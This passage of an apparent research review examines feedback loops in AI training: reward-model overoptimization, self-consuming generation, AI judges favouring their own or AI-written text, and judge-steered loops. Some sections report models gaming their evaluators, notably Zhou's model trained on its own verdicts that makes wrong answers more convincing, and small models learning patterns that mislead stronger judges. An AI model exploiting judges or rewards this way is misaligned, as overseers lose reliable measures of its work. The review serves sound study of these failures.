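d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning,

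where α and β are fitted constants (β here has nothing to do with the penalty strength). The score climbs at first and later falls. By the best-of-n formula, the whole gain is gone at twice the distance of the peak. By the reinforcement learning formula, it is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to points already seen.

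Noise in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher proxy scores still raises the true score on average, but by less than the proxy score rises. If noise makes up half the proxy's variance, the true score rises half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout that data, so the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping. As in the headline problem, a correlation that held over the old outputs fails over the new ones.

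Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. It acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Some newer methods train directly on comparisons and have no separate reward model to exploit, but they still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences serve as the true score. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

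More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as

√(min(log M, B)),

where M is the number of comparisons and B is the KL divergence allowed. Once B passes log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, against 57% for a straight line. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve. If the formula held exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the attainable gain by about 40%. A platform can collect clicks on an enormous scale, but even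 a perfect label gains it little once it already has a great many.

Companies can also retrain the reward model as the outputs change. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, collecting new gold labels on the latest outputs each time. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive if they restarted the generator from its original version each time. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best. Gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Generators that continued from the previous round's version, as in the kettle pipeline, often failed to recover from early damage.

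Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less optimistic about retraining. The generator's outputs determine what the next reward model learns from, and ordinary training ignores this influence. The generator can therefore fill the data with outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining on them can reinforce the error. In small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. The two papers are compatible if the details of retraining matter, as Wolf and colleagues found. Old comparisons continue to train the reward model on outputs that the current generator no longer makes.

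As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, all these experiments with a gold model leave out the error that arises when labels don't match what people want. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, fresh labels came from the gold model, so they corrected the reward model by the standard the researchers cared about. In an engagement pipeline, fresh labels are more clicks, which can correct a reward model that predicts clicks badly. But if exaggerated headlines draw more clicks than they deserve, a more accurate model will only help the pipeline find those headlines faster.

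### Changing tastes, mixed audiences and newcomers

The basic model assumes that the reward never changes. Wei and colleagues instead let users' preferences move a small step each round towards the average of what the generator shows them. Without reference data, the loop can then settle on any one of the outputs, and an output with a large enough early lead in both supply and preference permanently dominates. Which output dominates depends partly on the starting conditions, so its dominance is poor evidence that people would have preferred it under other conditions.

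In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Wei and colleagues, a population that began by preferring aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and one that began by preferring cats ended up with mostly cats. The experiment is weak evidence about changing tastes, because preferences moved only 1% of the way in each round and fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result. When 90% of the training data was real pictures, the classes stayed close to even from both starting points. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always leads to a single end point. But the proof relies on worst-case bounds, so at this experiment's settings it would apply only if selected outputs made up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. It therefore doesn't cover the stability they observed when selected outputs made up 10%.

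A single reward also treats all readers as having the same preferences. Real audiences disagree, and disagreement can protect variety. Two groups of readers might prefer different headline styles, with each group giving its favourite a factor of 1.5 and the other style 1.0. If the groups are equal in size and each makes its own picks from a large pool, both styles settle at 50%. A style that becomes rare recovers because its fans keep choosing it whenever it appears. But under Wei and Zhang's update, the minority's favourite recovers only while the larger group makes less than 60% of the picks. At 70%, it disappears, although 30% of readers still prefer it.

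*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes preserving variety by alternating between conflicting rewards during retraining, and describes mixing in real data as only a partial remedy. Under this proposal, someone has to decide which conflicts to include in training. An aggregate click rate isn't enough to make that decision because it doesn't show which group clicked. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies users whose individual preferences vary around a common reward, and uses reference data to stabilize the loop. This approach fits variation in taste better than it fits two groups who want opposite things.

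Finally, the basic model can't produce a kind of headline that the starting generator never writes, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves zero. In practice, new material comes from employees, new prompts, new products and other companies' models. A new style spreads only if its factor is above the current average. A style with a factor of 1.2 would have spread in the publisher's first round but would shrink in the eleventh, when the average is 1.34. Even a better style may spread slowly. If an employee added one with a factor of 1.6 at a share of 1% after round ten, it would take about 62 more rounds to match the exaggerated headlines' share. Developers can slow the narrowing by rewarding variety directly, as Baidu does with a diversity penalty in its advertising system.

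Selecting one generator's outputs for training can also affect other generators that learn from the same pool of content. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) describes experiments with two image generators, one of which learned only from real pictures and its own selected outputs. Raising the share of selected outputs in that generator's training data from 50% to 60% increased its reward and lowered the other generator's. A company can therefore improve its results by its own measure while making a competitor's content worse for the competitor's users, and neither company's A/B tests would be designed to detect the connection.

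## Controlled tests of whether AI judges favour AI text

In the headline example, an AI judge marked down exaggeration, which partly offset the effect of clicks. Real judges also have preferences that nobody chose. If a judge's score reflects a text's quality plus a bias, training on that score rewards the bias as well as the quality. Researchers have looked closely at favouritism towards AI text, since the judge is itself an AI model and may have written the text. A judge might favour its own outputs, the outputs of related models, AI text over human text, or any text labelled as its own. The evidence is much stronger for some of these preferences than for others.

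### Recognizing and preferring one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 each summarized 2,000 news articles, half from the XSUM collection and half from CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary of an article with another model's or with an existing human one. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. The researchers asked every question twice with the order swapped, because models often favour a text for its position.

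GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. GPT-4 recognized its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition accuracy.

That correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. Versions of the models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same correlation, so some other property of the models may cause both recognition and preference. Swapping the authorship labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the summary labelled as their own on XSUM, but made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail. Changing the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama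 2's in 89%, so Llama 2's choices are very weak evidence about the summaries themselves.

### Separating bias from quality

A judge that picks its own summary may be right that it is better. Panickssery and colleagues partly addressed this objection by comparing how two models judged the same pairs. If both models are unbiased and the first picks its own text 60% of the time, the second should pick its own 40% of the time, so the two rates should add up to 100%. In the experiment they added up to more. When the models disagreed, then, each tended to favour its own text, but the total doesn't show which of them was wrong.

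Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed subtracting a reference judgment. They write the chance that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b). Here δ is how much better the answer really is, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ turns a lead in score into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Their DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" one, is the

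average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

When two answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises the judge's rate of choosing its own answer from 50% to 62%, which gives a DBG score of 12 percentage points. When the judge's own answer is far better (δ = 3), the same bias raises the rate only from 95% to 97%. The score therefore depends on both the bias and how evenly matched the answers are.

Nobody can observe true quality, so Chen and colleagues used the majority vote of three other models as the reference, which changed some verdicts about whether a model favoured itself. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases, while the reference judges preferred Qwen's in 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of cases, would have suggested mild favouritism by Qwen.

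The researchers also had people compare 100 pairs of answers, and they agreed with the reference on 74. Two raters choosing independently at the same overall rates would agree on about 54, so the reference is informative but noisy. It also can't reveal a bias shared by all the AI models involved, because the subtraction removes it.

Small models had much higher DBG scores than large ones. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points, while a version with 14 billion parameters scored 2.1. Guessing could explain much of this difference, because a judge that picks at random gives its own answers about half the wins even if they deserve almost none. A weak model that guesses will therefore seem biased when its answers are compared with a strong model's.

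Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took comparisons that the judge's own answer should have lost and measured how often the judge voted for it anyway. Then they replaced that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, the original vote came from difficulty in judging, not favouritism. On a set of general instructions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, a difference of −0.2 points from its rate for the replacements.

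Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. About half the results lost statistical significance. The 89.6% figure is easy to misread because a judge with no favouritism that can't tell two answers apart would still vote for its own inferior answer about half the time, and all those votes count as explained.

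The remainder was sometimes large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points. In the Qwen2.5 family, the remainder on the same exam rose with model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Choosing a bigger judge may therefore reduce guessing but increase favouritism.

The baseline reversed the original result for news summaries. When its own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 voted for it less often than it voted for other models' worse summaries, by 22.8 points on XSUM articles and 17.8 points on CNN/DailyMail. The samples were only 104 and 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were worse, but these results make the 2024 experiment weak evidence that judges unfairly favour their own writing.

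### A judge's own outputs and those of related models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided the quality problem by using pairs of answers that were about equally good. Two models that took no other part in the study scored 2,000 answers, and a pair qualified if its scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Three human experts sorted a difficult sample of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their grouping matched the automatic one on 79.8% of pairs.

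Each of 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the answers shown in both orders. The baseline was how often the same judge chose a given answer in both orders when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese model, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a preference of 22.9 points for other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three had scores near zero.

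The baseline corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. It doesn't correct for a writing style that most judges favour, because it treats each answer in an outside pair as the given answer in turn. Part of LongCat's self-preference may therefore come from a style that other judges favour too. Still, self-preference varies so much between models that a developer can't assume the size or direction of a particular judge's bias.

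A judge can also favour a model that has learned from the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for inflated scores that arise when the judge is related to the model that produced the judged model's training data. The two may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

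In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, producing three "students" from each smaller model. The three original models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's rate would be 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. The researchers averaged this figure over the two judges in each pair.

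Leakage scores ranged from −1.5% to 37.1%. The highest came from Qwen-2.5-14B students trained on GPT-4o and Gemini output, tested on 500 hard questions. A score that high would result, for example, if each judge gave its own student about 69% of the wins and the other judge gave that student about 31%. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no leakage with either student model. Leakage increased with the share of AI-written data in the training set, and in further tests the smallest students had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features such as formatting.

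A judge with no previous exposure to a company's generator could therefore still be biased if the generator was trained on text from the judge's model family. Other work estimates smaller effects in the same direction. Reviewing the literature, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites same-family advantages of roughly 3 to 12 percentage points, including one of 3.4 to 8.4 points from an experiment in which no judge scored its own outputs.

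### AI text against human text

The largest of these effects is a preference for AI text in general. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked them to choose. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices. For products, they picked GPT-4's description over the human one in 77% to 95% of valid choices, depending on the model doing the choosing. Human judges picked it 36% of the time.

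On the Bradley–Terry scale, GPT-4's product descriptions scored about 0.6 points below the human-written ones when humans judged them, and between 1.2 and 2.9 points above when models did. If the human choices are the right standard, AI judges overrate the AI text by between 1.8 and 3.5 points.

In an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), research assistants preferred the human-written product description in 138 comparisons and GPT-4's in 59. For paper abstracts, they preferred GPT-4's in 167 comparisons and the human-written one in 88. The models may therefore have favoured AI abstracts partly because those abstracts were better. The researchers called the comparison with people preliminary because the sample was small and the assistants weren't real customers.

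Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the descriptions carried no author labels, so the models may not have been reacting to AI authorship itself. Laurito and colleagues had also described their test as one of style rather than recognition. The objection bears on whether the effect should be called discrimination, but it matters less for a content pipeline, where training rewards the style regardless of why the judge prefers it.

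The same models wrote and judged the text, so the data can also be used to test whether each model favours its own writing over other models' writing. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and separated how attractive each model's text was to all judges, each judge's general preference for AI text, and any extra preference for its own. For product descriptions, judges chose their own model's text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a true effect of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the counts come from the original researchers' public files.

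The older models in this experiment had similar preferences, so replacing one with another as judge would do little to fix the problem. These preferences could also weaken the reference data that limit drift in a loop, because an AI judge used to select training examples may discard human-written ones and keep AI-written ones.

### Labels that name the author

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the experiment by having models choose from ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a list of 200 sentences describing possible events, characters, settings and styles for a story. Each model chose the 20 it found most useful, and did this 30 times. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the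 time, about five times the rate expected by chance.

The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. This advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how high each judge tended to score, and dropped two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything.

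Next, for each judge, the researchers took 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one another model's. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, whichever model had made the selection. The true author had an effect of 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

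In a second test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. A label can evidently change which qualities a judge rewards as well as how high it scores overall. A pipeline might supply such a label by accident, for example if a draft appears in the conversation as the judge's own earlier message before the judge grades it.

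### A preference for predictable text

The leading explanation for the preference in unlabelled text is that judges favour wording that is predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. If every token had a probability of 50%, the perplexity would be 2, and at 10% it would be 10. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because the model chose likely tokens when writing it.

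*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as in effect treating the likelihood they assign to a text as a measure of its quality. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity (more predictable) text, whoever had written it. This would explain more than judges' preference for their own output, because related models learn from similar data and should find each other's text predictable, and most models may find typical AI prose more predictable than a person's.

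Chae and colleagues argue that their results count against the idea that judges favour text they find predictable. Each model had a distinct pattern of selection, so its own selections should have seemed familiar, but the blind scores showed no self-preference. They also argue that predictability can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical selection. The second argument is convincing for labels, but the first is weaker because every selection consisted of the same ready-made sentences. The earlier work concerned only a preference for familiar wording, which is different from a preference for a familiar choice of story elements.

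If the explanation is right, an AI judge adds a reward for typical phrasing to the objective. A KL penalty may restrain this bias less than it restrains other biases, because it penalises a model less for concentrating on texts that the starting model often writes than for moving to texts it hardly ever writes. The pipeline could then produce advertisements that all sound alike, even though they contain nothing false or odd.

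### Judges of images and captions

Advertising also needs judges that can assess images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can do this each write one caption for each of 4,500 photographs. The same 12 models then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for comparison and once without. The researchers standardized each judge's average scores to remove differences in generosity, then standardized the scores each caption writer had received from the 12 judges to remove differences in caption quality. A result of 1 means that a judge rated a writer one standard deviation above the 12 judges' average for that writer.

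All 12 models rated their own captions above this average, with or without the human captions. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score, about 3.0, close to the maximum possible with 12 judges. GPT-4o scored 0.55 with the human captions and 1.08 without them. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another. Nine of the 12 scores they gave each other were positive. These figures rank the judges by favouritism but don't show how much it matters, because a trivial difference can produce a large standardized score if the judges nearly agree about a writer.

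In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a photograph of some wood as beehives with a beekeeper, although the picture contained neither. Most judges scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks, above the average of 0.76 that it gave its own captions. An advertising pipeline in which the same model wrote and checked product captions could let such an error through.

### Remedies and their measured effects

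Researchers have tried to disguise the author, change the judge's instructions and combine several judges.

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite both answers in the same style | Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (Chen and colleagues) | DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the smaller model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger |
| Compare answers on five qualities separately and take the majority | Four judges with strong self-preference (Yang and colleagues) | Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat |
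| Reason step by step before choosing | Several model families, with the baseline for difficult judgments (Roytburg and colleagues) | Inconsistent; Qwen models became more biased |
| Combine five judges, with weights fitted to human ratings | Image captions without human captions to compare against (Koyama and colleagues) | The panel's standardized score for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, against GPT-4o's own 1.08 |

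Explicit labels are easy to hide, and hiding them should remove the shift that Chae and colleagues measured, although they leave open whether withholding authorship works reliably elsewhere. Disguising the writing is harder. Some earlier work replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased answers to make the author harder to recognize. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran that reading-comprehension set-up with their baseline, two of the three judges no longer favoured their own answers, so it is unclear how much bias there was for the disguise to remove.

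Rewriting the answers in a common style works better, but it may also bring them closer in quality, which can lower a DBG score even if the bias stays the same. In advertising, the judge is also supposed to assess the wording, so a score for the rewritten version may not apply to the text customers will see.

Having judges compare answers one quality at a time requires only a new prompt. But most of the improvement came from one judge, and the other three improved by less than 20% on average. With the new prompt, the judges could still pick out clearly better answers about as well as before.

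The mixed panel has the most direct evidence of preserving agreement with people. On one collection of human caption ratings, its rank correlation with people was 56.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect, against 56.1 for GPT-4o alone. On another, it was slightly lower than GPT-4o's, at 59.0 against 61.5. Koyama and colleagues calibrated the panel by using 26,382 human-rated samples to set each judge's weight, so the process still relied on people as labellers.

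A panel of judges can average out biases that differ between its members, but not a bias they all share. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, all five judges favoured GPT-4's text over the human text by a wide margin, so their average would have too. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one family of models for judging only, but acknowledges that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. Calibration against human ratings could correct a shared bias if the sample included enough human-written text and people's preferences were the right standard.

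Developers also need to check for order effects before trusting any of these corrections. Showing each pair in both orders is standard, but it doesn't recover a preference that the order has hidden. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. With both orders included, the AI text wins only 58% of the comparisons. In the runs Żatuchin could check, order decided 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

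### From a single comparison to a loop

All these experiments compare existing texts, and most compare texts by different authors. A loop, however, often selects among texts from a single generator. Suppose a judge adds half a point to everything its own model writes. If that model writes all 50 kettle advertisements, the half point doesn't change their ranking. It affects the result only if the advertisements compete with a person's or another model's, or if the judge accepts everything above a fixed score.

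When one generator writes all the texts, the judge's bias affects selection through features that vary from text to text, such as predictable phrasing. Most of the experiments don't measure how strongly a judge rewards those features when the author stays the same. Even a small reward could have a large effect over many rounds. If a judge picks the more predictable of two equally good headlines 52% of the time, a test with 200 comparisons would probably not detect the preference. But under the selection update with large pools, the ratio of predictable to less predictable headlines would grow by about 8% a round, and after 20 rounds it would be about five times as high.

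Conversely, a judge may strongly prefer AI text to human text yet have little effect on a generator whose outputs already share the features it scores highly. Clicks could reinforce or counteract the judge's preference, but none of these experiments included users' behaviour.

Training changes the texts, so developers would have to repeat the comparison on each round's outputs. They would also need people to make some of the reference judgments, since an AI reference may share the judge's bias.

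## Experiments in which a judge's score steers the system

When a judge's score decides what a system keeps, rewrites or learns from, the judge has a harder task than in those tests. It has to tell apart several similar versions of one item, and its mistakes can carry over into the next version.

### Revising tables on a judge's advice

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied a loop of this kind on a task with known answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted a picture of each table into HTML. The same model then compared the HTML with the picture, gave a score from 0 to 100 and listed up to five errors. The generator used this list to write a new version, and seven revisions produced eight versions of each table.

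Kim then compared every version with an answer key that neither the generator nor the judge had access to. The measure, TEDS, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many edits would turn one table into the other. The comparison covered 476 tables from company annual reports (FinTabNet) and 272 from a wider range of documents (OmniDocBench).

| Version kept | Change from first version, FinTabNet | Change from first version, OmniDocBench |
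|---|---|---|
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random choice among the eight | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Judge's favourite, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Judge's favourite, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Truly best | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Both collections contained better versions, but the judge mostly failed to identify them. On the annual reports, the version it scored highest was worse on average than the first attempt. When ties went to the earliest version, the top-scored version beat a random choice by 0.008 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.012), but when ties went to the latest, it was worse than a random choice by 0.004 (0.001 to 0.007). Quality tended to fall with each revision, so a rule that tends to pick early versions does well even if the scores carry no information.

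Ties were common because the judge gave about 80% of the annual-report outputs a score of 95 or more. Its scores were also unstable. When Kim had it score 312 outputs three times each, all three scores matched for only 69% of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not reliably beat random choice either, but Kim tested each on only 75 tables, which is too few to rule out a useful advantage.

A judge can agree fairly well with people overall and still choose badly among versions of one item. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing the top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, and among answers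 to the same prompt it was only 0.27. In a related test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison did not work in Kim's loop, where the judge picked the better of two differing versions slightly less than half the time.

### Acting on false criticisms

Kim also checked 48 of the judge's criticisms against the answer key. When the generator acted on a criticism that contradicted the key, quality fell in 13 of 16 cases (81%, 95% interval 57% to 93%). When it acted on a correct criticism, quality rose in 11 of 12 (92%, 65% to 99%). A language model had sorted the criticisms into these groups. When Kim sorted them again without seeing the model's labels, the 13 of 16 became 13 of 20 (65%, 43% to 82%).

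Of the 34 false criticisms that Kim classed as contradicting the key, 28 concerned real content in the picture that the dataset formats differently. In one example, the first version correctly placed a section label in an ordinary cell. The judge criticized this for hiding the table's hierarchy, and the generator turned the label into a full-width heading. A reader might not mind the change, and no human readers rated the tables. Still, the judge imposed its own formatting on a document that followed another convention, and an AI judge could do the same to a company's house style.

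To test whether bad advice had ruined the tables, Kim reran the loop on 99 tables with a general request for improvement in place of the specific criticisms. The average loss was 0.012 both with and without the criticisms, so asking the generator to improve a good table was apparently enough to make it rewrite parts that were already right. In a further test without criticisms, an instruction to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly required a change cut severe losses on the annual reports from 17 tables in 476 to 4, a reduction of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.4). Average quality did not improve.

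The average loss varied between runs and generators, and it did not recur when Kim later reran the loop without the criticisms or the instruction. In a check on 100 tables with other generators, the loop raised one weak generator's score by about 0.09 and lowered a strong one's by about 0.06. Repeated revision may therefore work better on poor first drafts than on good ones, but a company without an answer key can't easily tell which kind it has.

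### Training on the verdicts

Kim's generator never changed, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained one on a judge's verdicts. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to produce more answers like those it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, but the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%.

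Wrong answers had become more convincing, and the share of them that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. The judge's reward, rather than training itself, therefore caused the gap to widen.

Zhou writes the gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy as

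(share wrong × acceptance rate of wrong answers) − (share right × rejection rate of right answers).

The gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had kept accuracy low by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could do so, it began at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points. The danger is greatest where a generator often makes mistakes that look plausible. For the kettle shop, the danger is probably greater in claims about durability or savings than in the price, which a simple program can check.

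*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with judges that reason before scoring produced better generators than training with judges that do not. With enough training, however, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that misled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

### Search engines that rank and grade with language models

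Language models increasingly supply the relevance labels that traditionally came from search-quality raters, and they also rank the results. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this combination on 97 queries with human labels. A keyword search found 100 passages for each query, and several language models reordered them. The researchers also built artificial rankings from the human labels, one in the ideal order and others with deliberate errors. They gave the top ten results of each ranking a score from 0 to 1, first using human labels and then using labels from Gemini models.

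On the 2019 queries, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 with human labels, and the best language-model ranker scored 0.747. With labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the ideal ranking scored 0.864 and the same ranker scored 0.947, and every other language-model ranker also beat the ideal ranking.

Balog and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards rankers built on language models. Part of the reversal may have another cause, because the human score for the ideal ranking is circular too. The same human labels determined both the ranking's order and its score. Fresh labels from other people would probably have lowered that score somewhat. Even so, a company relying on Gemini's labels would have rejected the ranking that its human assessors preferred.

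The judge showed no sign of favouring AI-written text in this experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the judge, did not rate the rewritten passages as more relevant. Laurito and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong preference for AI-written product descriptions. The results may differ because this judge was asked about relevance, which should stay much the same when a passage is rewritten in a different style.

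*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* isolates the effect of using one judge both to steer a system and to evaluate it. The researchers used UMBRELA, an open-source judge similar to the one Microsoft uses for Bing, to evaluate the 60 best search systems from a 2024 competition. On the original systems, UMBRELA and human assessors disagreed about which system was better in only about 8% of pairs. The researchers then sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades.

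The sorting improved results as measured by human labels, so the judge was useful for ranking. However, its labels were a poor measure of the sorted results. Twelve of the sorted systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones. Very high scores were almost guaranteed because the same grades had set the order. More importantly, UMBRELA's labels became less reliable for telling which system was better. Disagreement with the human labels rose to 18% of system pairs. Among the top 20 systems, where a team choosing between two good systems needs a reliable comparison, the rank correlation fell to 0.44, which corresponds to disagreement on about 28% of pairs.

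Competitors can also exploit the gap. Balog and colleagues cite an entry designed to suit UMBRELA that placed fifth under automatic grading but 28th under human grading.

### Pages rewritten for AI answer engines

An AI answer engine reads web pages and writes a single reply, usually with citations. Generative engine optimization means changing a page so that these engines cite it or use more of it. The engine's choice of sources serves as the score that guides the writing.

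*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) automates the process with a system called AutoGEO. It compares documents to infer an engine's preferences, writes them as rules, and then either puts the rules into a rewriting model's prompt or uses them to train a smaller model. Website owners can update the rules as the engine changes. A person still chooses the objective and owns the page, but nobody has to read each new version.

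In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) finds that the risk of circular evaluation is greatest when one model rewrites the page, answers the query and scores the result. The model could favor the same phrase at all three stages even if the phrase doesn't help a reader.

The field's best-known result is that rewriting a page can raise its visibility by up to 40%. Martinez traces the figure to a 2024 experiment that gave GPT-3.5 five web pages and changed one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted towards text near the beginning, from 19.3% to 27.2%. The experiment did not count clicks, and it did not test whether an engine would find the page, because the page was supplied. It also did not strictly require the added facts to be true, so an optimizer on the kettle page could gain by inventing a statistic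 about energy savings.

Later tests were less encouraging. In a benchmark called C-SEO Bench, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement. Another benchmark, SAGEO Arena, included the search stage and used 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body of a page, which can make it more quotable, made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results there and 6% less likely to be cited in the end.

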